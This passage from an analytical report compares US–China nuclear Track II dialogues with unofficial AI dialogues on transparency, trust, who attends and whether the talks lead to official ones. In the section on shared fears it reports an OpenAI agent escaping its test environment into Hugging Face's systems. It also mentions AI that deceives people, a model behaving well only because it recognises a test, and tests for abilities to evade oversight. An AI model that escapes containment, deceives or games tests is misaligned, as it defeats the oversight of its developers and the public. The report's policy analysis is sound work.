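There is less evidence that the organisers of the AI dialogues borrowed their exercises from the nuclear ones. Schneider, who runs a war-gaming programme, did not mention the nuclear dialogues when explaining how the AI games developed. The group that met in Thailand also used role play. Invented crises are a common way to make people think about real ones, and the organisers did not need to learn the method from nuclear specialists. Nor did they need to learn from them to exchange written papers, another common practice, which participants in both the nuclear and the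 AI talks followed at their early meetings.

Unofficial US–China dialogues can produce joint texts, so the unofficial format does not explain why the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue has no joint glossary. In October 2025 another unofficial dialogue, on the digital economy, met in Beijing for the eighth time and discussed AI, semiconductors and mobile networks. Its American and Chinese members issued joint recommendations in a single text, the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Consensus Agreement* (2025). However, they mostly discussed commerce and regulation, and did not have to agree on which weapons an army may use.

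## Whether old disputes over transparency and trust return

The nuclear talks had problems besides vocabulary. Chinese experts disclosed little about their forces and preferred declarations to practical steps. Both delegations recited official positions, and neither believed the other's assurances. Quarrels about other subjects prevented some meetings. All five problems could recur in talks about AI.

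Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the old disputes over transparency and trust have returned. The AI talks are private, so the evidence is short announcements by the organisers, interviews with participants, and participants' signed essays. A dispute that appears in these sources is probably real, but participants may have kept others private, and organisers have little reason to publicise them.

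### What each side will disclose

American participants told the Chinese that China was the least transparent of the five recognised nuclear powers. According to Roberts, the Chinese pointed to a 2006 defence white paper with new material on nuclear weapons. They added that Washington was silent on what they most wanted to know, such as how much missile defence would be enough. Later they argued that the stronger country should be more open, because the weaker one has more to fear from hidden capabilities. Santoro reports a blunter argument, that secrecy is essential to deterrence when an arsenal is small. When the Americans asked how Beijing would keep control of nuclear weapons on submarines, they learned little.

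On AI, the main Chinese text is an essay by Sun Chenghao of CISS in the June 2026 collection by Xiao and colleagues. Sun writes that nuclear weapons and other strategic capabilities are too sensitive for much mutual transparency "in the near term", and also mentions the difficulty of verification and the lack of trust between the two countries. This partly continues the old dispute, because Sun is discussing the use of AI with nuclear weapons.

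In the same collection, Qi Haotian of Peking University is slightly more hopeful about military AI in general. Qi thinks the two countries might one day share some testing practices and some information about algorithm safety on a "limited and localized" basis.

The Americans also limit what they would share. Kahl's proposals for the AI dialogue included exchanging testing procedures but excluded code. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* also recommends exchanging testing protocols, for a short list of risks that the two countries can treat as technical problems, such as AI that helps people mount cyberattacks. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai accepts such exchanges if they are reciprocal. But China would not agree to "being folded passively into" reviews that the United States had designed alone, according to the newsletter *China-US launch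 AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

In the nuclear talks, the Americans mostly asked for transparency and the Chinese mostly declined. With AI, both countries have secrets to protect. American companies worry about Chinese competitors copying them, which gives them good reason to say less about how their models work. In August 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao 2026) described an argument in Washington over whether Chinese firms had "distilled" American models, meaning trained their own models on the output of American ones.

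Chinese companies let anyone download some of their best models. In this respect they disclose more than American companies that keep theirs private, which partly reverses the roles in the nuclear dispute, where China disclosed less. But a published model does not show how the PLA uses AI, so the dispute over military transparency remains.

### Principles and specific measures

In the nuclear talks, the Chinese pressed for declarations, above all American acceptance of mutual vulnerability, while the Americans recommended practical steps to build confidence. The gap narrowed once the experts discussed details. In the middle years they compiled a catalogue of confidence-building measures, including some for cyberspace and outer space, and a group of American and Chinese experts published a joint study in 2012. Even so, Roberts considers the lack of agreement on cooperative measures one of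 the series' failures.

The former senior official who took part in the talks in Thailand told DefenseScoop that the Chinese approach "almost anything" by working out big principles first. This is one American's sweeping claim, but Sun's essay gives it some support. On military AI, Sun advises the two governments to build on principles they have already agreed on instead of "rushing into substantive military dialogues or technical cooperation."

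Sun wants to extend the principle in the November 2024 human-control statement to other nuclear powers, naming Britain, France and Russia, and perhaps to other strategic weapons, which Track II groups could help define. As Noelle Camp and Michael Bachman of Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, point out in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), Britain and France had already made a similar commitment with the United States in 2022. Russia would therefore be the most important addition of the three.

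Sun also wants to make the principle more detailed. The two countries would divide nuclear weapons systems and possible conflicts into stages of deployment and decision-making, then look for specific risks at each stage. Sun gives no worked example, but a simple one might go like this:

1. A radar detects what may be an incoming missile.
2. A computer assesses whether the warning is genuine.
3. Officers prepare options for a response.
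4. The country's leader decides.
5. Crews carry out the order.

The human-control statement covers the fourth stage. An AI system could still make a mistake at the second stage and leave the leader a few minutes to respond to an attack that was not happening. Going through the stages would let the two countries discuss at which ones they could accept AI. Sun thinks that a complete ban on AI in nuclear command is unrealistic and that the countries should also consider AI's benefits, so they need red lines that both can accept.

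Sun therefore asks for principles now and offers a way to make them specific later. Xiao's August article is already more specific. It suggests that the two governments agree on types of critical infrastructure to protect, draw up a voluntary "negative list" of unacceptable cyber activities involving AI, and set up a joint technical working group.

Americans have sometimes been the ones offering principles. In November 2023 Washington put forward a declaration of broad norms for the responsible military use of AI, and China declined to sign it. Camp and Bachman suggest that Beijing may not have wanted to limit its military options. Whatever the reason, this dispute can't be explained by China preferring principles and the United States preferring detail.

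### Repeating official positions

Roberts writes that in the last years of the nuclear series, Chinese experts said the same things about arms control as they had in the 1990s. On missile defence, they repeated official talking points that echoed the Russian president's.

The official AI talks in Geneva in May 2024 ended in much the same way. In their statements afterwards, the United States complained of China's "misuse of AI", and China criticised American "restrictions and pressures", which Camp and Bachman take to mean export controls.

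No comparable account of an unofficial round exists. Hass recalls meetings of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue that seemed to make no progress, but does not say whether participants were repeating themselves. The group has moved from autonomous weapons to loss of control, which at least gives them something new to discuss. But participants in the nuclear talks also kept finding new subjects in the early years.

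Chinese participants set out official positions in their essays. Qi summarises both governments' policies at some length and finds them compatible in spirit. But a public essay is poor evidence of what its author says in a private meeting.

### Assurances that nobody believes

American officials used to assure the Chinese that US missile defences could stop only a limited attack. Chinese experts were unconvinced, and they later had better reason for doubt when Congress deleted the word "limited" from the law on missile defence and Trump announced the goal of destroying any missile launched against the United States. The Americans doubted that China would keep its no-first-use promise in an extreme crisis.

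The group that met in Thailand in 2024 had encountered the same disbelief in an earlier exercise about an AI weapon that mistakenly kills a foreign pilot. "Nobody's going to believe either side," the former official told DefenseScoop.

Assurances about AI weapons are harder to check than those about missile defence. A Chinese analyst who distrusted American statements about missile defence could still count the interceptors and follow the tests. Finding out why an AI weapon fired may require its records, code and training data, all of which an army has strong reasons to hide. Each country's reluctance to disclose them makes its assurances less credible.

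Xiao's August article describes this suspicion spreading to ordinary products. The Trump administration has restricted imports of advanced Chinese humanoid robots and internet-connected power inverters on security grounds. A Chinese national database of software flaws listed what it called a backdoor in Claude, an AI model from the American company Anthropic. The Chinese technology company Alibaba then banned its staff from using Claude.

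Two authors in the June collection try to work around the disbelief. Qi proposes a channel for clarifying suspicious events that involve AI, without trying to settle who is to blame. Each government would quickly send the other a few agreed facts:

- when the event happened and which sector it affected
- how confident the government was about who or what had caused it
- any signs that someone had faked it
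- what the government had done to stop it spreading

Dong Ting of CISS wants the two governments to have a few hours to consult before they respond politically to incidents such as an inflammatory video that may be fake. Dong's model is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. During the Cuban Missile Crisis the year before, the Americans had needed almost twelve hours to receive and decode one message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev.

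Either arrangement would give the two governments more time. But a government that believed it was under attack could dismiss the other side's messages as part of the attack.

The old argument over where trust has to begin has also returned. Chinese nuclear experts used to say that confidence spreads from the leaders down. Xiao similarly argues that the main obstacles to cooperation on AI safety are "less technical than political", and that official talks need a minimum of mutual confidence to succeed. Xiao asks both governments to avoid new sanctions just before a meeting. But Xiao would also start with emergency contacts in the relevant agencies, the kind of modest, working-level step the Americans used to recommend.

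### Cancelled meetings

China postponed nuclear meetings in 2008 and 2018 over American arms sales and sanctions. Neither Brookings nor CISS has reported a similar postponement in the AI dialogue. Brookings noted in 2024 that the dialogue had lasted through two American administrations, a pandemic and growing rivalry, and it has since continued into a third administration.

Organisers do not usually announce meetings that fail to happen, so this record may slightly understate how often they did. The nine-month gap between the Munich and Dubai rounds in 2025 was much longer than the gaps just before and after it, but there is no evidence that anyone had planned a round in between.

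Some unofficial nuclear talks have also continued, so the AI dialogue is less exceptional than it looks. The talks that stopped in 2019 were the large ones that the Pentagon funded and serving officers attended. NTI has kept up its Track II talks on nuclear security with CACDA since 2018, although official work on the subject has broken down. In December 2025, Chinese and American experts spent two days in Beijing discussing nuclear deterrence and the effects of AI on nuclear security. It was the third meeting in a series that the Grandview Institution runs with Inter Mediate, a British mediation organisation, according to CUSEF, which supports it. The AI dialogue may have survived because it is privately funded, meets in third countries and does not include serving officers, rather than because of its subject.

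AI researchers now face some of the pressures that weakened the nuclear dialogue series. Li Bin wrote in 2020 that participants needed political assurance that nuclear dialogues were legal, after officers at American airports had harassed some of them. Xiao wants researchers to be able to discuss AI safety without fearing that doing so will make future travel harder, and warns that sanctions and retaliation could undermine the new official dialogue.

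| Nuclear form | AI form | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| China disclosed little about its forces and said secrecy protected a small arsenal | Both countries guard military AI, and American companies also fear copying | Sun and Qi in Xiao and colleagues; Brookings | Present |
| China wanted declarations, while the United States wanted practical steps | Sun prefers agreed principles for now, but Chinese authors also propose detailed measures | DefenseScoop; Xiao and colleagues; Xiao | Unclear |
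| Both sides recited official positions, some unchanged for decades | Officials exchanged familiar complaints in 2024; nobody has described this in the unofficial rounds | Camp and Bachman; Brookings | Unclear |
| China doubted assurances about missile defence; Americans doubted no-first-use in a crisis | Neither side would believe that an AI attack was an accident | DefenseScoop; Xiao | Present |
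| China postponed meetings over arms sales and sanctions | No reported cancellation in 14 rounds | Brookings; Xiao and colleagues | Absent so far |

### Old habits or lasting interests

Secrecy and disbelief might have returned because nuclear veterans brought them into the AI dialogues, or because the two countries still have the same reasons to be secretive and suspicious. If the veterans were responsible, these problems should appear mainly where veterans took part, and the veterans' other old arguments should have returned too, but neither seems to be true.

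Xiao, Sun, Qi, Dong and Lu Chuanying wrote the June 2026 collection. None of them is among the three documented nuclear veterans on the Chinese AI team, yet distrust between the two countries is a theme in much of what they wrote. The officials who met in Geneva in 2024 may also have had no background in the nuclear dialogues. Camp and Bachman list the National Security Council and the State and Commerce Departments on the American side. The Chinese sent people from the Foreign Ministry, the Party's foreign affairs office, and agencies for science, planning, industry and the internet. Neither list includes a defence ministry or military command, though some of the diplomats could have attended nuclear meetings earlier in their careers.

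The American side of the AI dialogues has no documented veterans of the nuclear dialogues, but one old American objection has returned. Americans used to complain that nobody could verify a no-first-use pledge, and Kahl now points out that an inspector cannot easily tell whether a drone uses AI.

Qi's essay is the most striking case because it takes up the central Chinese argument of the nuclear talks. Qi writes that AI may help a stronger country find and destroy a weaker one's nuclear forces before they can strike back, so the weaker country might feel it had to use its weapons or lose them. Qi proposes a no-first-use pledge, preferably a mutual one. Chinese experts had made almost the same argument about American missile defences and precise conventional weapons. China's worry about whether its arsenal would survive an attack now extends beyond those weapons to AI, and Qi could share that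 worry without having attended a nuclear dialogue.

Veterans of the nuclear dialogues seem to have dropped many of their old topics in the AI dialogues. Li Bin and Liu Chong both spoke at AI rounds, but the known agendas include neither missile defence nor mutual vulnerability. The announcements are short, however, and could easily leave out a heated exchange.

This evidence favours lasting interests as the explanation, but it does not rule out that the old positions were passed on less directly. Chinese nuclear experts have published their arguments, and Li and Wu Riqiang both work at Tsinghua, where younger colleagues could learn them in conversation. Participant lists from more talks would help settle the question only if the organisers also described the disagreements. For example, Tencent News names several members of the Chinese delegation to another AI dialogue in February 2025, which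 Wang Chao, a former senior diplomat, chaired. It calls the meeting successful, but that does not show what the participants disagreed about.

### The same Chinese hosts with European guests

CISS also discusses AI and security with Europeans, and comparing those talks with the US ones could help show whether Chinese experts' secrecy about AI comes from habit or from rivalry with the United States. They should be less secretive with Europeans if the cause is rivalry, but not if it is habit.

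CISS and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation in Geneva, held four rounds of a China-Europe dialogue on AI in 2024 and 2025. More than 30 scholars attended the last round, in Munich, according to CISS's *The Fourth Round of the China-Europe Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). People from technology companies and international organisations also took part in the series.

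CISS's *Summary and Key Outcomes* (2026) describes a familiar sequence in which experts sorted AI risks into types, worked through scenarios, and then discussed confidence-building measures. In one scenario, a military AI system misidentifies civilian ships, and the countries have no standard way to communicate about the incident. In another, an AI-enabled weapon causes unintended harm in a war zone, and the participants have to decide whether the system, its operators or the people who oversaw the decision are at fault.

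They identified transparency as one of the main challenges, but they meant something different by it. They worried that AI systems are "black boxes" whose decisions people cannot explain, and that countries have different rules on access to data and the disclosure of algorithms. They proposed research, exchanges of information and more closely aligned regulatory standards. The summary contains nothing like the Chinese argument that secrecy protects the weaker side.

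This supports the view that the American dispute comes from military rivalry. Europeans worry about China's military AI, but they are not preparing to fight China over Taiwan, and Chinese planners do not fear that European forces will destroy their nuclear missiles. The comparison is imperfect because the two organisers wrote a joint summary and may have left out the sharper exchanges. They mention differences in priorities but do not specify them.

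The European talks also weaken the idea that general language comes from distrust between China and the United States. The experts recommended starting with technical problems such as bias and reliability, and improving communication about incidents. These recommendations are less specific than Qi's list of facts to exchange in a crisis, even though the Europeans were easier partners. Experts from any country often settle for general wording when they have to agree on a text.

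A fifth round followed in February 2026, in the same month and city as the fourteenth Brookings–Tsinghua round. According to *CISS Hosts the 5th Round* (2026), the participants discussed terrorists and other non-state groups misusing advanced AI, and how countries might monitor and report AI incidents. Both subjects now also come up regularly between Chinese and American experts.

### Shared fears

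Chinese and American participants increasingly name the same dangers. Xiao singles out AI that helps people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, and Edelman and Hass gave much the same list in the Brookings podcast from Geneva. Edelman was also struck to hear from Beijing that the technology was moving too fast for the government to keep up, which American officials have said about themselves for years. Xiao (2026), in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust*, doubts that the two countries can be partners in AI but thinks they share a duty not to create a systemic risk together.

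Shared fears are not a reason to conclude that the old disputes will matter less this time, because the nuclear experts had them too. They worried about nuclear terrorism and North Korea, and the Chinese regarded non-proliferation as an exception to the differences that otherwise made cooperation difficult. The two countries even opened a nuclear security centre together outside Beijing. But the argument over missile defence remained unsettled, and according to NTI, the rivalry eventually derailed official cooperation on nuclear security as well.

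The threat of terrorists using cyberattacks or biological weapons resembles these earlier fears because the danger comes from a third party, so the two countries can discuss it without revealing much about their own forces. Cyberattacks are more awkward to discuss when the attacker might be the other government. To be of much use, a "negative list" of the kind Xiao proposes would have to restrain governments as well as criminals.

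Loss of control is different again, because each country's own systems are the source of the danger. To show why cooperation matters, Xiao cites reports that an AI agent from the American company OpenAI escaped during testing into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. An open Chinese model from the company Z.ai helped to contain it. But anyone can use an open model without asking its makers, so this required no trust between the two countries. Xiao also proposes that governments tell each other about unexpected behaviour by advanced models, which would take a good deal of trust. After an incident like this one, Washington would have to admit to Beijing that an American company had lost control of a powerful system, and disclose enough for Beijing to believe that it was an accident.

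## Whether nuclear policy experts are the right people for AI

Deciding whom to invite to the Beijing and Hawaii dialogues was fairly simple, because nearly everyone who designs, operates or negotiates about nuclear weapons works for a government. An American could often ask an officer or a weapons scientist about Chinese missiles or warheads, even if the answer was unhelpful.

Knowledge of AI is more scattered than knowledge of nuclear weapons. Companies know how their models behave and how easily people get round the safeguards. Militaries know which tasks they want to automate, and foreign ministries know which limits their governments might accept. A dialogue that covers drone accidents, terrorists' use of AI and loss of control needs people from all three, and few of them have any experience of arms control.

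### What nuclear experience is good for

Nuclear experience helps most with AI in nuclear command. An engineer may be able to say how often a program mistakes a satellite launch for a missile, but someone else has to know how officers check a warning, how many minutes that leaves the country's leader, and who can stop an order once the leader has given it. Chinese experts are interested in this too. CISS's podcast *Can AI Dialogue Rebuild Trust?* (2026) has a segment on the risks of putting AI into early-warning and command systems.

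Crisis management also carries over. Nuclear specialists have spent decades thinking about leaders who are short of time, unsure what the other side intends and afraid of looking weak, and an accident with an AI weapon could put leaders in the same position. But the specialists may not know how such a weapon fails. If a tired crew fires by mistake, the other crews are probably still reliable, whereas a software fault may affect every drone running the same program. A government that wanted to reassure its rival might have to ground the whole fleet, and it would need engineers to recognize that.

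Nuclear experts' experience with verification applies only partly to AI. Arms control negotiators know what to ask about any proposed limit: what would count as a breach, whether the other side could detect it, and how much a cheat could gain before being caught. Their usual methods help less, because a trained model is a file, and inspectors cannot count copies of a file the way they count missiles. Lewis, who thinks arms control is the wrong framework for AI at present, also told the Brookings audience that negotiators lack the necessary data, according to China Daily. Experience in stopping the spread of nuclear material is also of limited use. Police can recover stolen uranium, but a company cannot recall a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, after publishing them.

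Nuclear experience is little help with the AI models themselves. Missile negotiators do not learn from their work how to tell whether a model is behaving well only because it has recognised a test.

Camp and Bachman want more scientists and industry experts in Track 1.5 and Track II talks to identify technical problems and solutions. They would give a key role in organising the talks to the US national laboratories, including a centre at Sandia, where both work. The laboratories employ scientists who understand verification and military secrecy, but they could not replace companies in the talks, because companies build the leading AI models.

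### Who attends the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

The clearest attempt to bring in a company came in Bali in June 2024, when one of the five sessions dealt with the prospects of American and Chinese AI companies. Michael Sellitto, head of geopolitics and security at Anthropic, gave one of the two main talks. Lu Chuanying, then at a Shanghai think tank, gave the other, so only the American side had a speaker from a company. Sellitto spoke again in the session on official AI talks, where participants called for more professional exchanges at a technical level, CISS reported.

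Sellitto worked on policy rather than building models. But a company's policy executive can tell the group which safeguards the company already uses and which rules it would resist, while a former defence official can only guess. However, neither CISS's account of the November 2025 Dubai round nor the announcement of the Munich round three months later mentions a company.

Parts of the Dubai agenda were nevertheless technical. Participants worked through scenarios about loss of control, AI systems that behave inconsistently, and threats from non-state groups. The dialogue has therefore moved towards subjects that companies know best, but there is little sign that more company staff have joined it. Some may have attended without CISS naming them.

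CISS has not named a Chinese AI developer as a speaker at any round. The nearest equivalents are the two researchers from a Chinese military university who joined the terminology group. CISS has contacts at Alibaba, which develops some of China's leading models. Fu Hongyu, who heads a research group for Alibaba's technology ethics committee, was a guest on a CISS podcast episode in which the guests discussed the first-hand experience that industry can bring to Track II. CISS introduced the guests as having extensive experience of such dialogues but did not say which dialogues they had joined.

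Eight days before the podcast appeared, CISS held a seminar on the risks of the most advanced AI and possible US–China cooperation. Participants included people from Alibaba's research institute and the PLA's National Defense University, according to Tsinghua CISS. The Chinese team can therefore consult companies and the military at home and share what it learns with the Americans. This helps somewhat, but the Americans would have to wait for answers to follow-up questions.

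No serving officers are named either, so the dialogue seems to include few people who build AI and few who would use it in a war. But few of its members came from the nuclear talks, so the complaint that AI needs different people is about foreign policy and security experts in general.

### Dialogues with scientists and business people

Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, counts 12 unofficial AI dialogues between China and the West, according to ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*. Three dialogues built on other models have published enough for a comparison.

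The first is a dialogue that the Chinese People's Institute of Foreign Affairs (CPIFA) runs with Americans. Craig Mundie, a former head of research and strategy at Microsoft, and Larry Summers, a former treasury secretary, chair the American side. Wang Chao, CPIFA's president, chairs the Chinese side. The second meeting took place by video on 7 August 2024, according to CPIFA (2024), and the third followed in February 2025.

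Chinese companies are more visible in this dialogue than in any other in this section. CPIFA's report on the third meeting lists Liang Zhixiang, a senior vice president of the technology company Baidu, and Mei Tao, the founder and chief executive of the AI company HiDream.ai. The scientist Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and Xue Lan, who heads an AI governance institute at Tsinghua, also attended. The Americans brought a changing group of people from government and business, whose names the organisers did not publish.

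The delegations discussed current risks in AI governance and what to do about them. They agreed that the subject was important and that they wanted to keep talking, but they announced no agreement on specific measures. There is no public sign of a fourth meeting.

American AI companies reportedly also met Chinese experts in Geneva in 2023, the year before the official talks there. Without a public list of participants or a joint text, outsiders cannot tell from those meetings what company staff add to a dialogue.

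### The scientists' statements

At the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), scientists from China, the West and elsewhere meet and sign public statements. Four scientists started the series in October 2023: Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour; Stuart Russell of Berkeley; and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua. The Safe AI Forum, which organises the meetings, developed within the research organisation FAR.AI and became independent in late 2024, according to FAR.AI's *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*.

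Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* compares IDAIS to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons, and credits Pugwash with influencing several arms control treaties. The comparison comes from a friendly source, since Noema is the magazine of the Berggruen Institute, which collaborated on one of the IDAIS meetings. But scientists also had a long history of unofficial nuclear talks, and IDAIS resembles those more than it resembles the meetings in Beijing and Hawaii.

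At the first meeting, in Oxford, Bengio wanted developers to "demonstrate the safety of their approach" before training or deploying a system, according to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*. In Beijing in 2024, the participants drew up red lines for AI development. That September, they and governance experts spent three days in Venice discussing how to enforce those red lines, according to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). In July 2025, they met in Shanghai to discuss AI systems that deceive people, and called for international cooperation to keep advanced AI under human control, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*.

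The fifth meeting, in London in April 2026, produced a statement on cyberattacks and biological weapons, which appears in full in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). The signatories expected that within a year, people with very few resources would be able to carry out some cyberattacks that had previously required a state. They wanted governments and developers to agree on thresholds for a model's hacking ability. A model that crossed one would have to undergo testing, and its developer might have to delay a wider release while trusted defenders used it to find and fix flaws. They wanted a legal agreement to back this up because they did not think voluntary promises were enough.

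Their advice on biological weapons shows what technical participants can add. A company that runs a model on its own servers can check who is using it, watch for suspicious requests and train it to refuse them. These safeguards are much weaker once anyone can download the model and alter it. For downloadable models, the signatories therefore recommended removing the most dangerous biological material from the training data. They conceded that this would only slow the spread of dangerous knowledge. A group of strategists might have asked for strong safeguards on every model without noticing that downloadable models need different ones.

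However, the statement covers only attacks by individuals and groups outside government. The signatories asked the United States and China to take particular responsibility for coordinating the response, but did not discuss what the two countries' armies and intelligence services might do to each other. Scientists from rival countries find it harder to agree on that subject than on terrorism.

The series also includes fewer company representatives than its subject might suggest. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) mentions some corporate signatories of the Beijing statement, but *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (Tsinghua IIIS, 2026) describes the London participants mainly as scientists and governance experts. They know how AI works, but most of them cannot commit a company to delaying a release.

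### The digital economy dialogue

The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations runs the digital economy dialogue with a Chinese partner, the China-U.S. Green Fund. At the eighth meeting, in October 2025, Dennis Blair, a retired admiral and former director of national intelligence, led the American delegation, and Xu Lin, the fund's chairman, led the Chinese one. The Chinese members included the executive secretary of the country's semiconductor industry association and the dean of Peking University's school of integrated circuits. The Americans included investors, an insurance executive and a lobbyist for technology companies. Xiao Qian of CISS also attended, which links this dialogue directly to the Brookings one.

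Neither delegation list names anyone from a leading AI company. The members seem to have seen this as a problem. In the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025), they call for a high-level dialogue on loss of control between leading AI laboratories and safety experts, shielded from pressures between the two governments. They also want more technical experts on government delegations and suggest a separate dialogue on commercial AI.

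Other specific recommendations are that the two countries agree not to launch cyberattacks on each other's AI data centres or critical infrastructure, and that they make their methods of testing AI compatible. The members thought compatible methods were more realistic in the near term than identical standards. The data centre proposal goes further than the London statement in one respect, because it would restrain the two governments themselves.

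The members also had trouble with vocabulary. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so it does not exactly match the American term "AI security", which refers mainly to dangers such as cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. Such misunderstandings evidently arise even without nuclear strategists present.

### Whether these dialogues did better

The table compares the three dialogues with the Brookings–Tsinghua one.

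| Dialogue | Organisers | Participants | Meetings | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brookings–Tsinghua | Brookings and CISS | Mostly scholars and former officials; one Anthropic executive named | 14 rounds, 2019–2026 | Separate glossaries; essays by individual members |
| Mundie–Summers | CPIFA, with Mundie and Summers chairing the American side | Former officials, scholars and executives, including one from Baidu | Third meeting in February 2025; none announced since | Agreement that the subject matters and that talks should continue |
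| IDAIS | Safe AI Forum and partners | Mostly AI scientists, with governance experts | Five, 2023–2026 | Public statements, the latest with detailed measures |
| Digital economy | National Committee and China-U.S. Green Fund | Former officials, scholars and business people | Eight by October 2025 | Joint recommendations in a single text |

IDAIS and the digital economy dialogue, which have no known veterans of the nuclear dialogues, have published more agreement than Brookings and CISS. The lack of veterans is probably not the reason, since the Mundie–Summers dialogue has no known nuclear veterans either and has published the least of the four. Former diplomats and officers also worked with computer scientists on the paper on testing military AI, and they agreed on a single text.

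The dialogues also have different purposes. IDAIS participants meet partly to sign a statement, and people who expect to disagree with it can stay away. Private talks may benefit from not producing one. Samm Sacks, an expert on Chinese technology who joined several AI dialogues in Shanghai and Beijing in the summer of 2026, said people could be more candid when they felt no need to reach a consensus "that would become public", according to NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026). Publications are therefore an incomplete measure of what participants learned from each other, although outsiders have little other evidence.

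Subject matter explains more of the difference. Neither the London statement nor the digital economy text deals with AI in nuclear command, or with what a government should do after its AI weapon kills someone by mistake. Brookings and CISS have worked on such questions, which are harder to settle and require military knowledge. Replacing their security experts with computer scientists would probably produce better proposals on model safety and worse ones on military crises.

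### What engineers might give away

Engineers could make the talks more precise, but they also know things their employers and governments want to keep secret. Guest and Williams of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, described this problem early, in May 2024. They worried that participants might spread knowledge of how to build powerful AI or reveal how powerful their own country's AI was.

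Knowledge can spread unintentionally because some techniques make a model both safer and more capable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people judge a model's answers, and developers train it to give more of the kind those people prefer. This makes harmful answers rarer, but it also makes the model more useful for other purposes, including military ones. Some research into the inner workings of models seems to have helped developers build models that handle longer texts. An engineer who explained such methods to help a rival avoid accidents might also help it catch up.

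An engineer could reveal a capability without explaining any technique. Some participants might do this deliberately to build trust, and others might do it by accident. For example, asking how to contain a model that keeps breaking out of its test environment would suggest that the engineer's company had one. Guest and Williams point out that a rival could use such information to prepare countermeasures or attack a weakness, or might act more boldly because it was less uncertain about what it faced. They are less sure that disclosure would intensify the race to build AI. They cite one mathematical model in which it does, and another in which it does so only when a small lead greatly improves a competitor's chance of finishing first.

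The nuclear policy talks carried less risk of revealing sensitive technical knowledge, since hearing how a Chinese general thinks about deterrence does not help anyone build a warhead. Weapons scientists also work under secrecy rules throughout their careers and are used to watching what they say, though this did not prevent the laboratory exchanges of the 1990s from ending.

Guest and Williams recommended choosing the agenda carefully. Participants could safely compare how companies organise outside audits, or discuss which uses of AI both countries should rule out. Some technical subjects, such as how to detect abnormal behaviour in a system, would also be fairly safe. They were more cautious about testing. They recommended discussing the general rules for safety tests, but the only technical details they recommended discussing were about tests for abilities that might help a model evade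 human oversight.

This advice is useful, but policy scholars can already discuss many of the safest topics without help, so a strict agenda would remove part of the reason for inviting engineers. Guest and Williams also don't address the difficult questions of how much leakage would be worth accepting in return for safer AI and what to do about spies who target people because they attend such meetings.

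By 2026 the American government was more worried about distillation. It accused Chinese companies of stealing intellectual property this way and threatened sanctions, NPR reported. Companies can distil a model by collecting its answers, so keeping engineers out of the talks would not prevent it. But a company that thinks its competitors are copying it has less reason to send anyone to meet them.

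The gap between the two countries' models had also narrowed. The best Chinese models were about 3 per cent behind on benchmark scores, compared with 15 per cent earlier in the year, according to Bloomberg Intelligence figures cited by China Daily in October 2026. American engineers therefore have less to teach their Chinese counterparts about models already on the market. But those scores are a poor guide to unreleased models, and a careless remark about one of these could do more damage.

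Each country also wants to learn more than it reveals. The former officials in Chow's report want Washington to learn from official talks, so they are hoping for the kind of disclosure that Guest and Williams warned about. Chinese officials know this, which may be one reason so few Chinese developers appear in these dialogues. Some admissions are harmless, however. Shanahan told NPR that Chinese participants in the talks on military AI now acknowledge that China is behind in some areas, which Americans could have learned from published test results.

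Several recent proposals try to avoid the problem by having each country test its own models. The scientists in London wanted the leading AI countries to build their own ability to run such tests, and to share warning signs of AI-enabled attacks. The digital economy group recommends compatible methods, and with these each country could interpret the other's results without examining its models. Kahl's plan to exchange testing procedures but not code follows similar reasoning.

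Such limits would be hard to keep to in conversation. A test of whether a model can help someone design a pathogen has to include dangerous questions, so a precise explanation of the test could also be dangerous. Engineers who understand the models would have to work out beforehand how much participants can safely say, even if no engineers take part in the dialogue itself.

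## Whether unofficial talks lead to official ones

The Pentagon stopped paying for the Beijing and Hawaii dialogues partly because they had not led to an official dialogue. The unofficial AI talks have done better by that standard. American and Chinese officials met to discuss AI in May 2024 and again in September 2026, and the two governments have agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. But official talks can follow unofficial ones without resulting from them, and governments rarely credit unofficial meetings, so the evidence of influence is patchy.

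### The official nuclear record

The unofficial series grew partly out of the failure of official talks. Roberts counts three occasions, in 1991, 1996 and 2006, when leaders agreed to official nuclear talks that achieved little. Roberts also describes a 1997 summit where Presidents Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin agreed to a high-level nuclear dialogue, which China was then reluctant to hold. (This may be a fourth failure, or the 1996 one under a different date.) In 1998 a group of American experts began studying how to proceed, and in 2000 they recommended deeper dialogue. Gill's roundtable in Beijing followed in 2002.

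In April 2006 President George W. Bush suggested to President Hu Jintao that General Jing Zhiyuan, the commander of China's nuclear missile force, visit the United States and start a dialogue with the head of Strategic Command. Two years later the two defence ministries held a seminar for experts at the Pentagon. Yao, writing in the Roberts volume, attributes the seminar partly to repeated American requests and does not mention the Beijing dialogue, which had begun four years earlier, as a cause. The ministries agreed to hold a second session, but it never took place. Later in 2008 the Pentagon decided to sell arms to Taiwan, and China suspended military exchanges generally.

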